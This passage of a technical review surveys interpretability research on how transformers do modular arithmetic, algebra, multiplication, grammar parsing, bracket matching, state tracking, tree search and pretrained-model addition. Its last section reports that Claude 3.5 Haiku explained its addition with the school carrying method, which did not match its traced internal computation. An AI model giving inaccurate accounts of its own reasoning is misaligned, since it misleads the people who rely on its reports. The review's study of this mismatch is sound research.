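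Several different sets of matrices can represent a group. The network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely used two. One assigns each rearrangement +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, so by itself it only halves the list of candidates. Scores from the two sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using those scores alone cut the test loss by 70%. Networks that started from different random weights often learned different sets, and in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that one can predict the family of solutions but not which member a given network will learn.

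Researchers disagree even about which family of algorithms these networks learn. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different method, which relies on cosets (blocks of related elements). The earlier account was supported by a good fit and successful ablations, so such evidence can be consistent with more than one description of a procedure.

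McCracken and colleagues propose a template that would cover all these accounts. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which replaces one large remainder problem with several small ones. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on up to 88. The answer is 10, the only number on both lists.

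A prime modulus has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to numbers close together on its circle. In the table for 3 + 5 modulo 7, the k = 1 circle gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and the k = 2 circle to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. They also proved that enough randomly chosen frequencies are very likely to separate the right answer from the rest, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at the same rate.

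The template is too general to show whether a network uses a Clock or a Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They examined one Clock model and one Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published, looking at the inputs to groups of MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both models, these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle.

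Yet Zhong and colleagues had measured a real difference between their two models. The models' values were 0.17 and 0.85 on a scale from 0, where the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between a and b, to 1, where it doesn't depend on that distance at all. The disagreement seems to be partly about how different two networks must be before we say they run different algorithms.

### Multiplication in another order

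Fourier analysis of models trained on modular multiplication at first revealed no such neat structure. Furuta and colleagues (2024) and Doshi and colleagues (2024) reported solutions that used all the frequencies instead of a handful. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a model to multiply modulo 113, using Nanda and colleagues' architecture and settings. Under the usual analysis, the spectrum was again nearly flat.

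The structure appeared when Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they return to 1. The power to which we must raise 3 to get a number is that number's discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6, we add their logarithms, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up the number whose logarithm is 5. It is 5, which is also the remainder when we divide 12 by 7. Multiplying modulo 7 is therefore the same as adding modulo 6, once we replace each number with its logarithm.

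With the numbers in this order, four frequencies stood out in Nguyen's model. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 496 each followed a single frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. The model had apparently learned to multiply by adding logarithms on circles. Nguyen found similarly sparse patterns for ten prime moduli, and in about 80% of runs with different random seeds for modulus 113. But this short workshop paper reports no ablations, so the evidence that the model uses these frequencies is weaker than for addition.

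The same weights looked like noise in one order and like a procedure in the other. Mathematicians call such a choice of coordinates a basis, and any search for a procedure has to pick one. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Too much freedom in the choice brings the opposite danger, as when Sutter and colleagues' flexible search found a "carry" that Llama-3.1-8B didn't use. Nguyen's reordering carries less of that risk, because it comes from the mathematics of multiplication and wasn't fitted to the model. (Starting from a base other than 3 would only relabel the frequencies.)

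### When tokens have no fixed meaning

In all of these experiments, a token always stands for the same thing, so a network can store its place on a circle. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) removed this possibility by training a four-layer transformer on sequences in which the letters get new meanings each time. Each sequence contains 200 facts such as "rt=w", which means that r combined with t gives w. The letters stand for elements of small groups, so r might be the number 1 in one sequence and a reflection of a square in the next. The model can only work out what r does from the other facts in the sequence.

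Given enough facts in a sequence, the model studied by Todd and colleagues could complete another fact almost perfectly, even when neither that fact nor its reversed version appeared elsewhere in the sequence. It also did well on eight-element groups it had not seen in training. Todd and colleagues found that it used rules about where letters occur, rather than the Fourier geometry of earlier models.

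If m, r, t and w stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in addition modulo 4, the correct completion of "rt=" is w. When "rt=w" has already appeared in the sequence, the model can copy the answer. A single attention head in the last layer does most of this copying. Todd and colleagues patched its output from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it wasn't, which raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08.

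If only "tr=w" has occurred, the same head copies from that fact instead. This is commutative copying, which works in groups where order makes no difference. In other groups it can give the wrong answer, but the head seems to copy anyway. It raised the score of the letter it attended to more than 97% of the time, even when that letter was wrong.

Another rule relies on recognizing the identity element. A fact such as "rm=r" shows that m is the identity. When the model then has to complete "mt=", one head raises the scores of both m and t, while the copying head lowers the score of m, which leaves t as the answer. Todd and colleagues triggered this artificially by shifting the activations for an ordinary question towards those for identity questions, which made the model score both letters in the question about equally. When they then added a false fact that made one letter look like the identity,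 the model shifted towards the other.

The most elaborate rule is closure-based cancellation. Suppose the model has to complete "rt=" after seeing these four facts:

rr=t, rm=r, tt=m, wr=m

Combining two elements of a group always gives an element of the same group, a property called closure. The letters that have occurred in facts with r or t are r, t, m and w, so rt should be one of these. In a group, combining r with different elements also gives different results. Because rr=t and rm=r, rt can be neither t nor r. By the same reasoning, tt=m rules out m, which leaves w.

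Todd and colleagues tested this rule with an interchange intervention. They took the set of possible letters from one sequence and the set of excluded letters from another, and predicted which letter would remain. When they swapped in the set of possible letters, the model gave the predicted letter 99.8% of the time. They had to search for the part of the activations to swap, so the caution about flexible searches applies too.

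The model was much less reliable at using associativity, which means chaining several facts together to get a new one. It correctly answered 60% of questions designed to test this, compared with 97% or more for each of the other rules. Across test sequences where copying was impossible, the identity rule could solve 29% of the questions, cancellation another 39% and associativity another 17%, for a total of 85%. The model answered 87% correctly despite its weakness at associativity, so it probably has another method that the study didn't identify.

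These rules refer only to the roles that letters play, so they are more clearly symbolic than rotation. But each is only a heuristic on its own, because it works only when particular facts are present, and commutative copying sometimes gives the wrong answer. The contrast with modular addition suggests that transformers represent tokens geometrically when their meanings are stable and learn rules about roles when they aren't. Language models are trained on both kinds of token, since "27" always means the same number while the meaning of "x" changes. Consistent with this, pretrained models do place ordinary numbers on circles.

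### Why four-digit multiplication is hard to learn

A transformer can fail to learn arithmetic even when each symbol has a stable meaning. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After training on 80,800 examples, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

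Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. One way to multiply is to calculate a running total for each column k of the answer:

total for column k = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

In each column, we add the digit products and any carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry the rest to the next column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column, with the carry, gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

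When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit of the answer depends on a single product of digits, while the thousands digit depends on four products and on a carry that six more can affect. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies, because the model has to gather information from digits spread across its input. Their model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest.

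The comparison model, which was the same size, succeeded because it was trained with implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first include all the intermediate steps, and the researchers remove a few more tokens of these steps in each epoch until only the question and answer are left. After 13 epochs, the model got every test answer right without writing any steps.

The successful model seems to split the work between its layers. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one pair of digits, and the model stores information about their product at that position. In the second layer, heads collect the products needed for the current digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, for example, they read from two positions. At one, the first layer had attended to a₂ and b₀. At the other, one first-layer head had attended to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂. Two layers are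 enough because the model stores these products while it is still processing the question and generating earlier digits. Probes also recovered the running totals much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed. Bai and colleagues describe their account as partial, and the evidence for this split comes mainly from where the heads attend. They did not swap one stored product for another to test whether the answer changed as predicted.

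Circles also appeared in the successful model. In its final layer, even and odd digits lay on two parallel pentagons. Waves with periods of 2 and 5 produce this shape. A formula with six Fourier terms typically explained 99% of the variation across the ten digits in the final layer, and 84% in the digits' initial vectors. Six terms explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers on average, so the final-layer result is the more impressive.

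If the model failed because it lacked the running totals, teaching it to compute them should help. Bai and colleagues added a second training objective that required the model to predict the running total at each digit of the answer from the output of two second-layer heads. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written chain of thought. This result is the best evidence for their diagnosis. The method is less useful as a remedy because someone must already know the right intermediate quantity, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it is specific to this task.

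Scale may help more than the 12-layer experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests. They cite an earlier study by Yang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95%. The large models that Bai and colleagues give as examples are GPT-4 and Llama-3.2 90B, both now old, and the models in their experiments are tiny. Their paper is therefore weak evidence for the University of Chicago's claim, in an article about the research, that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication.

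Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis and argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a row. Wei laid out the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid. A small network then repeatedly updated every cell using only the values of that cell and its immediate neighbours, which moved products to the correct column and passed carries along it one cell at a time. The network had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, but it correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to 4,096 bits.

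Wei's setup made multiplication much easier for the network. The grid already contains all the products, the training data gave the correct next state for every step, and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. A transformer trained on the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. Wei's result shows that a machine can multiply using only local steps. But Bai and colleagues' transformer received its digits in a row and had two layers to produce each digit of the answer, so it had to combine distant digits.

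## Small transformers trained on grammars, state tracking and search

A four-digit multiplication problem has the same layout every time, so an attention head can learn which positions to read. In a sentence or a computer program, the position of the relevant symbol varies. A closing bracket, for example, may match an opening bracket two tokens earlier or two hundred. Researchers have therefore also trained small transformers on grammars, shuffled objects and trees, where a model has to infer the structure of its input before using it.

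### Parsing a made-up language

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with several others. To produce a string, we start from a single root symbol and apply rules until only terminal symbols remain, the ones that can appear in the finished string. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed grammars whose strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3. These are some of the lowest rules of one grammar:

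10 → 8 9 9

8 → 1 2

9 → 1 1

9 → 3 3

9 → 1 2 1

The symbol 10 can therefore become 8 9 9 and then 1 2 1 1 3 3. Recovering the symbols from the string is harder. If we read the opening 1 2 1 as a 9, we are left with 1 3 3, and no rule produces anything that begins with 1 3. We have to go back and read 1 2 as an 8. Six rounds of replacement produce a full string, which typically has hundreds of symbols.

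The standard solution is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and reuses the results for longer ones. For each stretch of the string and each symbol, it records in a table whether the symbol can produce the stretch. In the example, 8 can produce positions 1 to 2, and 9 can produce both positions 3 to 4 and positions 5 to 6, so 10 can produce all six. The table also records that 9 can produce positions 1 to 3, although no parse of the full string uses this result.

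Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers and 86 million parameters) from scratch on 4.9 billion tokens of such strings. The training data didn't include the rules or any symbol above the terminals. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the models usually completed it grammatically. Memorization can't explain this, because the hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ valid strings.

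Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to predict which higher symbol each position belonged to at every level. For the hardest grammar, in a model whose attention takes account of the distance between tokens, the probes were 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the level. The same probes reached 45% to 71% on an untrained network, so part of their accuracy comes from the probes and the input. The activations at the end of a symbol's stretch and at the positions immediately around it were enough to identify the symbol. Attention heads also attended more strongly between the ends of neighbouring stretches, even after the usual effect of distance was subtracted. Dynamic programming needs such links. For example, to join the 8 that ends at position 2 to the 9 that ends at position 4, a model has to read position 2 from position 4.

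Allen-Zhu and Li take this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, though they consider it nearly impossible to say which version, since the table can be filled in a vast number of orders. But their evidence comes from probes and attention patterns, without the swaps that could test a procedure. One of their comparison models also weakens the argument from attention. Its heads always average the last 1, 3, 7 and so on up to 255 tokens, regardless of content, so they can't single out the ends of stretches. Yet this model matched the hardest grammar's probabilities more closely than the original GPT-2 design did, and probes read the higher symbols from it about as well as from the others. Flexible attention based on distance did better still, so flexibility helps, but a model can evidently track most of the grammar without it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth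 context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) points out that this work leaves open how training finds such a procedure, and from how much data.

### Brackets and misleading attention

Matching brackets is a much simpler grammar problem, but even there an attention pattern can be a poor guide to how a model works. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep. The string "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A textbook program keeps the open brackets on a stack, adding each new one to the top and removing it when its closing bracket arrives. The next closing bracket must match the one on top. We might therefore expect a trained model to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that did.

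Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. Attention patterns varied widely between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Across 40 such starts, the average difference between two models' patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth.

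A model doesn't need a visible stack if the vectors for matched brackets cancel out. In "([]", for example, if the vectors for "[" and "]" add up to zero, only "(" is left, so the next closing bracket must be ")". If several brackets are open, the model also needs their depths, which the first layer can provide. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer that spreads its attention evenly over all positions can handle bracket strings of any length. The versions they trained with even attention exceeded 99% accuracy, though their attention patterns showed no trace of the brackets.

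However, the ordinary models had not learned a fully general procedure, and their accuracy fell well short of perfect on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. According to the theory, if matched pairs cancel only approximately, their remainders can build up over a long string. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding a training penalty whenever putting a balanced group of brackets in front of a string changed the model's output. The penalty made the cancellation more exact and improved accuracy on long strings. In this task, a property of the whole computation was more informative than looking at any one head. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that inspect components one at a time, but say this criticism doesn't contradict attempts to understand whole circuits.

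### Following a series of swaps

A model that tracks a changing situation has to combine a series of updates, which is how *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking in general. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with objects that change places. Suppose A, B and C stand in a row and we make four swaps:

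| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C |
| places 1 and 2 | B A C |
| places 2 and 3 | B C A |
| places 1 and 3 | A C B |
| places 1 and 2 | C A B |

Li and colleagues found two ways in which transformers get the last row, and neither goes through the table from top to bottom.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring updates in pairs, like the shortcut for automata described earlier. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end of the row, and so do the last two. Making this move twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

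The parity-associative algorithm first counts swaps to work out whether the order is even or odd. Each swap changes the order from even to odd or back, so after four swaps it is even, which leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. A second calculation, also done by combining neighbours, determines which of these is correct. If it shows that B comes last, for example, only CAB fits. Li and colleagues don't fully specify this second calculation because models did it differently from run to run, and they suspect that it relies partly on memorization. The method therefore combines a heuristic with something closer to an algorithm.

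They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects, and trained models to predict the order after each rearrangement. Their main test was a form of activation patching. They took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, ran the model on the second sequence, and copied in activations from the first sequence at one layer, for every position up to a chosen point. If the model combines neighbours, the effect of the first rearrangement moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length, so at each deeper layer a much longer stretch must be copied to restore the first sequence's answer. Both kinds of model showed this pattern. The parity models also had a middle zone where copying recovered part of the answer but left its parity wrong, as the parity-associative account predicts.

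Other evidence was consistent with this. In the parity models, probes could decode parity from early layers, and some early attention heads distinguished odd rearrangements from even ones. With three objects, the clearest such head attended significantly more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model of the other kind, no head did so at more than 3.3% of lengths. Li and colleagues say that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model runs either algorithm. They did rule out that any model worked through the rearrangements one at a time or used the fixed-depth method that theory allows for three objects.

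By default, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Pythia-160M, on the permutation task. They also trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, starting from both pretrained and random weights. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn the parity version. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained. Model size made little difference. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned. Training first on parity pushed even pretrained Pythia models towards the parity version. So pretraining can influence which algorithm a model learns later, but the experiments don't show that pretrained models already use either one to follow a story or a game, and Li and colleagues leave that question open.

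The associative models generally did better on long sequences, but both kinds were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell sharply. Limited depth doesn't obviously explain the drop, since 12 layers are enough for 4,096 rearrangements if each layer doubles the stretch it covers. The models had learned a procedure that is correct in outline, but their implementation of it worked only up to about the training length. In the parity models, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full order did, so the counting part was more robust.

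### Working backwards through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a model to find paths in trees. Each problem lists the links of a 16-node tree in shuffled order and names a root and a goal. The model has to write out the path from the root to the goal. The model has six layers, with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

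Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3, 3→5, 3→6 and 5→8, the root is 1 and the goal is 8. At node 1, nothing shows whether to go to 2 or 3. But every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the path back from 8 involves no choices. It goes to 5, then 3, then 1. The model's first step must therefore be 3, and it needs this whole chain before it can write that step.

According to Brinkmann and colleagues, the model finds the chain in a single forward pass through backward chaining, climbing from the goal one link per layer. The attention head in layer 1 first copies each link's starting node to the position of its end node, and copies the goal to the final position. The head in layer 2 then finds the link that ends in 8 and retrieves its starting node, 5. Layer 3 retrieves 3, and layer 4 retrieves 1. Because layer 1 is used for preparation, only five layers are left for climbing, so the method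 can cover at most five links.

The account was tested with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input that the account treats as equivalent. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two links above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect performance. For paths of up to five links, such swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the grammar models because the hypothesis specified in advance which differences between inputs should be irrelevant to each head.

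For longer paths, the model also starts chains from other nodes in the tree. It stores these at positions whose tokens carry no further useful information, such as commas, and later joins them to the chain from the goal. Replacing the stored chains had no effect on paths of up to four links and very little at five, but it clearly disrupted longer ones. If these chains still don't cover the path, the last two layers use a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This heuristic is often right because a node without children can't lead to a goal further down, and long paths in these trees have few side branches.

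One model contains an exact procedure with a depth limit, a way to extend that limit, and a rule of thumb for the remaining cases. Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed in detail only problems that list the links from the leaves up to the root, but they say that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms with minor variations.

Writing out the chain could replace some of this depth. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it. The model also has to detect when it has reached the root and start reversing the path.

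### Recursion and repeated layers

Climbing a tree means applying the same rule again to each result. Structural recursion is the more general version, in which a procedure handles a structure by calling itself on a smaller part of it. *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) covers two such tasks, listing the nodes of a tree and adding 1 to a binary number. With the lowest digit written first, the second takes two rules. If the first digit is 0, change it to 1 and stop. If it is 1, change it to 0 and add 1 to the rest. The number 11 is 1101 in this notation, and the rules turn it into 0101, then 0011, which is 12. (The intermediate string is only half finished, since the 1 still has to be added to what follows the first digit.)

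The models in that study saw only inputs and answers, so they had to infer the recursion from examples. A later paper on the same tasks, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), reports that models with one or two layers could learn a single step of the binary task perfectly. Stacking one such layer for each step would solve the whole problem up to a fixed depth. The difficulty is learning to repeat the step, and Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes this harder because the model must fit the entire recursion into one forward pass, which encourages shortcuts.

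Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, built the repetition into the model. The task is to solve networks of formulas modulo 23. If x₇ is 20 and x₄₂ is 2, then x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ is 22, and further variables depend on x₂₃. An answer is correct only if every variable is right. The models were trained on networks of up to 32 variables and tested on networks of up to 128. The accuracy of standard transformers trained to write a chain of thought fell rapidly as networks grew beyond the training sizes.

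The new design repeats the same layers, using more repetitions for larger problems. Training corrects the intermediate states as well as the final values. Between repetitions, the model converts its states into discrete symbols, so that they keep the same form however many repetitions there are. It also learns to correct its own errors. With all four features, it perfectly solved networks several times larger than any in training. The first layer fetches the names of the variables in each formula, and the second uses those names to fetch their values from elsewhere in the sequence.

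This is the kind of length generalisation that the swap-tracking models lacked. But the designers supplied much of the procedure, as Ito and colleagues did for nested expressions. The result shows that a transformer can learn the individual operations well enough to repeat them many more times than it did in training. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary transformer would learn from problems and answers alone.

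### Variable names that never appeared in training

A symbolic algorithm should also work when its symbols are renamed. From "p implies q" and "p" we can conclude "q", whatever p and q are called. Transformers trained on logic problems often fail when the variable names were absent from training, and earlier work traced part of this failure to difficulty copying unfamiliar tokens.

*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause in the last layer. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. Training only lowers the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, and it does so in much the same way for all of them. Lazić and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that the unembeddings of such tokens collapse to nearly the same vector. If u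 and v are both new names, the model gives them almost equal scores, so it may be unable to write v rather than u even when it has correctly worked out that v comes next.

So failure on new names is poor evidence that a model has learned no general rule, because the problem may lie in the last step, after the reasoning is done. Lazić and colleagues got models to generalise to unseen names by combining more varied data, freezing or resetting the token vectors, and a small change to the architecture that makes copying easier. Their account also explains the success of active forgetting, an existing technique that resets the token vectors from time to time. Todd and colleagues' algebra model avoided the difficulty because all its letters appeared in training, even though their meanings changed from one sequence to the next.

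### Complete answers and nothing but the task

In each of these tasks, researchers can calculate the correct intermediate results as well as the answer: which symbol covers each stretch of a string, the order after each swap, or the parent of each node. This let Brinkmann and colleagues find pairs of trees that share one particular node, and let Li and colleagues compare sequences whose final orders have the same or opposite parity. Like Eberle and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li want to compare a model with a known algorithm, and they argue that most of the impressive abilities of language models have no known algorithm. A standard grammar of English wouldn't have suited their purpose, because its sentences average 28 tokens and are so unambiguous that a model with about 100,000 parameters can learn it.

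The models are also trained only on data for their task, which affects what they learn. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained only on flawless strings, continued a string correctly only about 30% of the time after random changes to about 15% of its symbols. With errors in the training data, the figure rose to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error, even when only a tenth of the training strings contained any. Brinkmann and colleagues' model could use commas as scratch space because they had no other function in its data, which also had separate tokens for a node at the start of a link and at the end. In ordinary text, a comma affects what comes next, and a name is the same word wherever it appears. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether large language models solve such problems in a similar way.

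## How pretrained language models do arithmetic

Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on general text, correctly adds two numbers below 100 in 98% of cases without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers who have examined it and similar models largely agree that a few attention heads bring information about the two numbers to the final position, where MLP neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. They disagree about whether these neurons carry out an algorithm.

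### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their circuit for Llama3-8B, which has a faithfulness of 0.96, contains most of the MLPs but very few attention heads. Each of these heads copies information from one number, or from the operator, to the final position. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

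To find out what these neurons do, researchers plotted how strongly each one responded to different pairs of numbers and worked out which answers' scores it raised. One neuron in layer 24 responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. It therefore responds to "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, such as the first number being even. Each neuron changes the scores slightly, and together they give 158 the highest score. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't raise the score of any particular answer, and seem to prepare information for later layers.

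They then sorted the top neurons into types automatically. A neuron might respond to numbers in a certain range, to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number, or to a pattern of digits. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one type. The criterion was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems that fit the type. The researchers also defined the types themselves after looking at plots, and they acknowledge that this could impose human categories on the model.

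Ablation gives better evidence that the rules matter. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that implement one type of rule, accuracy on the problems to which that rule applies fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. The team also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

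On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong than to the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots of the model at many stages of training, heuristics explained most of the arithmetic from the earliest snapshot that could do it well. The heuristics did not replace an earlier method, unlike rotation, which replaced a table of sums in the small networks trained on modular addition. At each stage, the neurons that survived into the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution.

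Nikankin and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models do arithmetic using many memorized, largely unrelated rules, rather than a robust algorithm or recall of whole answers.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers, and came to a different conclusion about some of the same models. They took GPT-J's vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 after its first layer and looked for repeating patterns. The clearest had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the vectors also had a component that grew steadily with the number. A path that goes round in circles while moving steadily in one direction is a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number a as

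helix(a) = C × B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which they fitted to the model's activations, places these values in the residual stream.

A number's position on each circle depends only on its remainder after division by the period, so we can add two numbers by adding their remainders circle by circle. For 36 + 59:

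| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Consequence for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | it is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | it is close to 95 (or 195) |

The model could tell 94, 95 and 96 apart using only the circle of period 100 if it could read that circle exactly, but they are spaced less than four degrees apart, so a little noise could confuse them. The circles with shorter periods separate them clearly. The steadily growing component can distinguish 95 from 195.

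To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum, replaced the first number's vector with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the new number's complete vector. A summary made of the nine directions in which the vectors varied most raised the score by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by only 3.09. Fitting the helix to numbers in a shuffled order didn't work, so its success isn't simply due to having nine adjustable parts. Removing the helix from a number's vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

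The helix explains other operations less completely. It did better than the nine-direction summary when GPT-J subtracted 23, but worse when the model divided by 5, multiplied by 1.5 or solved x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the model's representations of numbers may have further structure that matters for those tasks.

They argued that GPT-J adds with the Clock procedure, the rotation Nanda and colleagues had found in a small network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the helix for a + b, which has nine values, reproduced the effect of the final position's vector better than a 27-direction summary did. The inputs to individual neurons also followed waves in a, b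 and a + b. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons with such waves and ablated the rest, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs take in the helices for a and b and output the helix for a + b, but not how the MLPs carry out this central step. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate this calculation.

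The models may not be using the Clock procedure, since the Pizza procedure also produces waves in a + b, and so could a large enough collection of rules about remainders. The evidence that the models represent the sum on a helix is much stronger than the evidence that they compute it by multiplying sines and cosines. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is related to its different type of MLP, and accept that a model could combine the Clock with other methods.

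### Claude 3.5 Haiku and its explanation

Evidence from a commercial model also suggests that language models do arithmetic through several parallel calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. Neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced each other and the answer, then tested this account by suppressing features in the original model.

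For 36 + 59, they found two main paths. One combines the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. This is essentially the combination of a size estimate and a last-digit rule described at the start of this reference, and it doesn't require the model to carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

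When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the calculation they had traced. The mismatch isn't very surprising, since the model was trained on many human explanations of addition and has no obvious reason to have learned to report on its own features. A fluent description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that a model used column addition to answer.

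The traced account is a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes, which still capture only a fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also doesn't explain the attention patterns. The example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add this way, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

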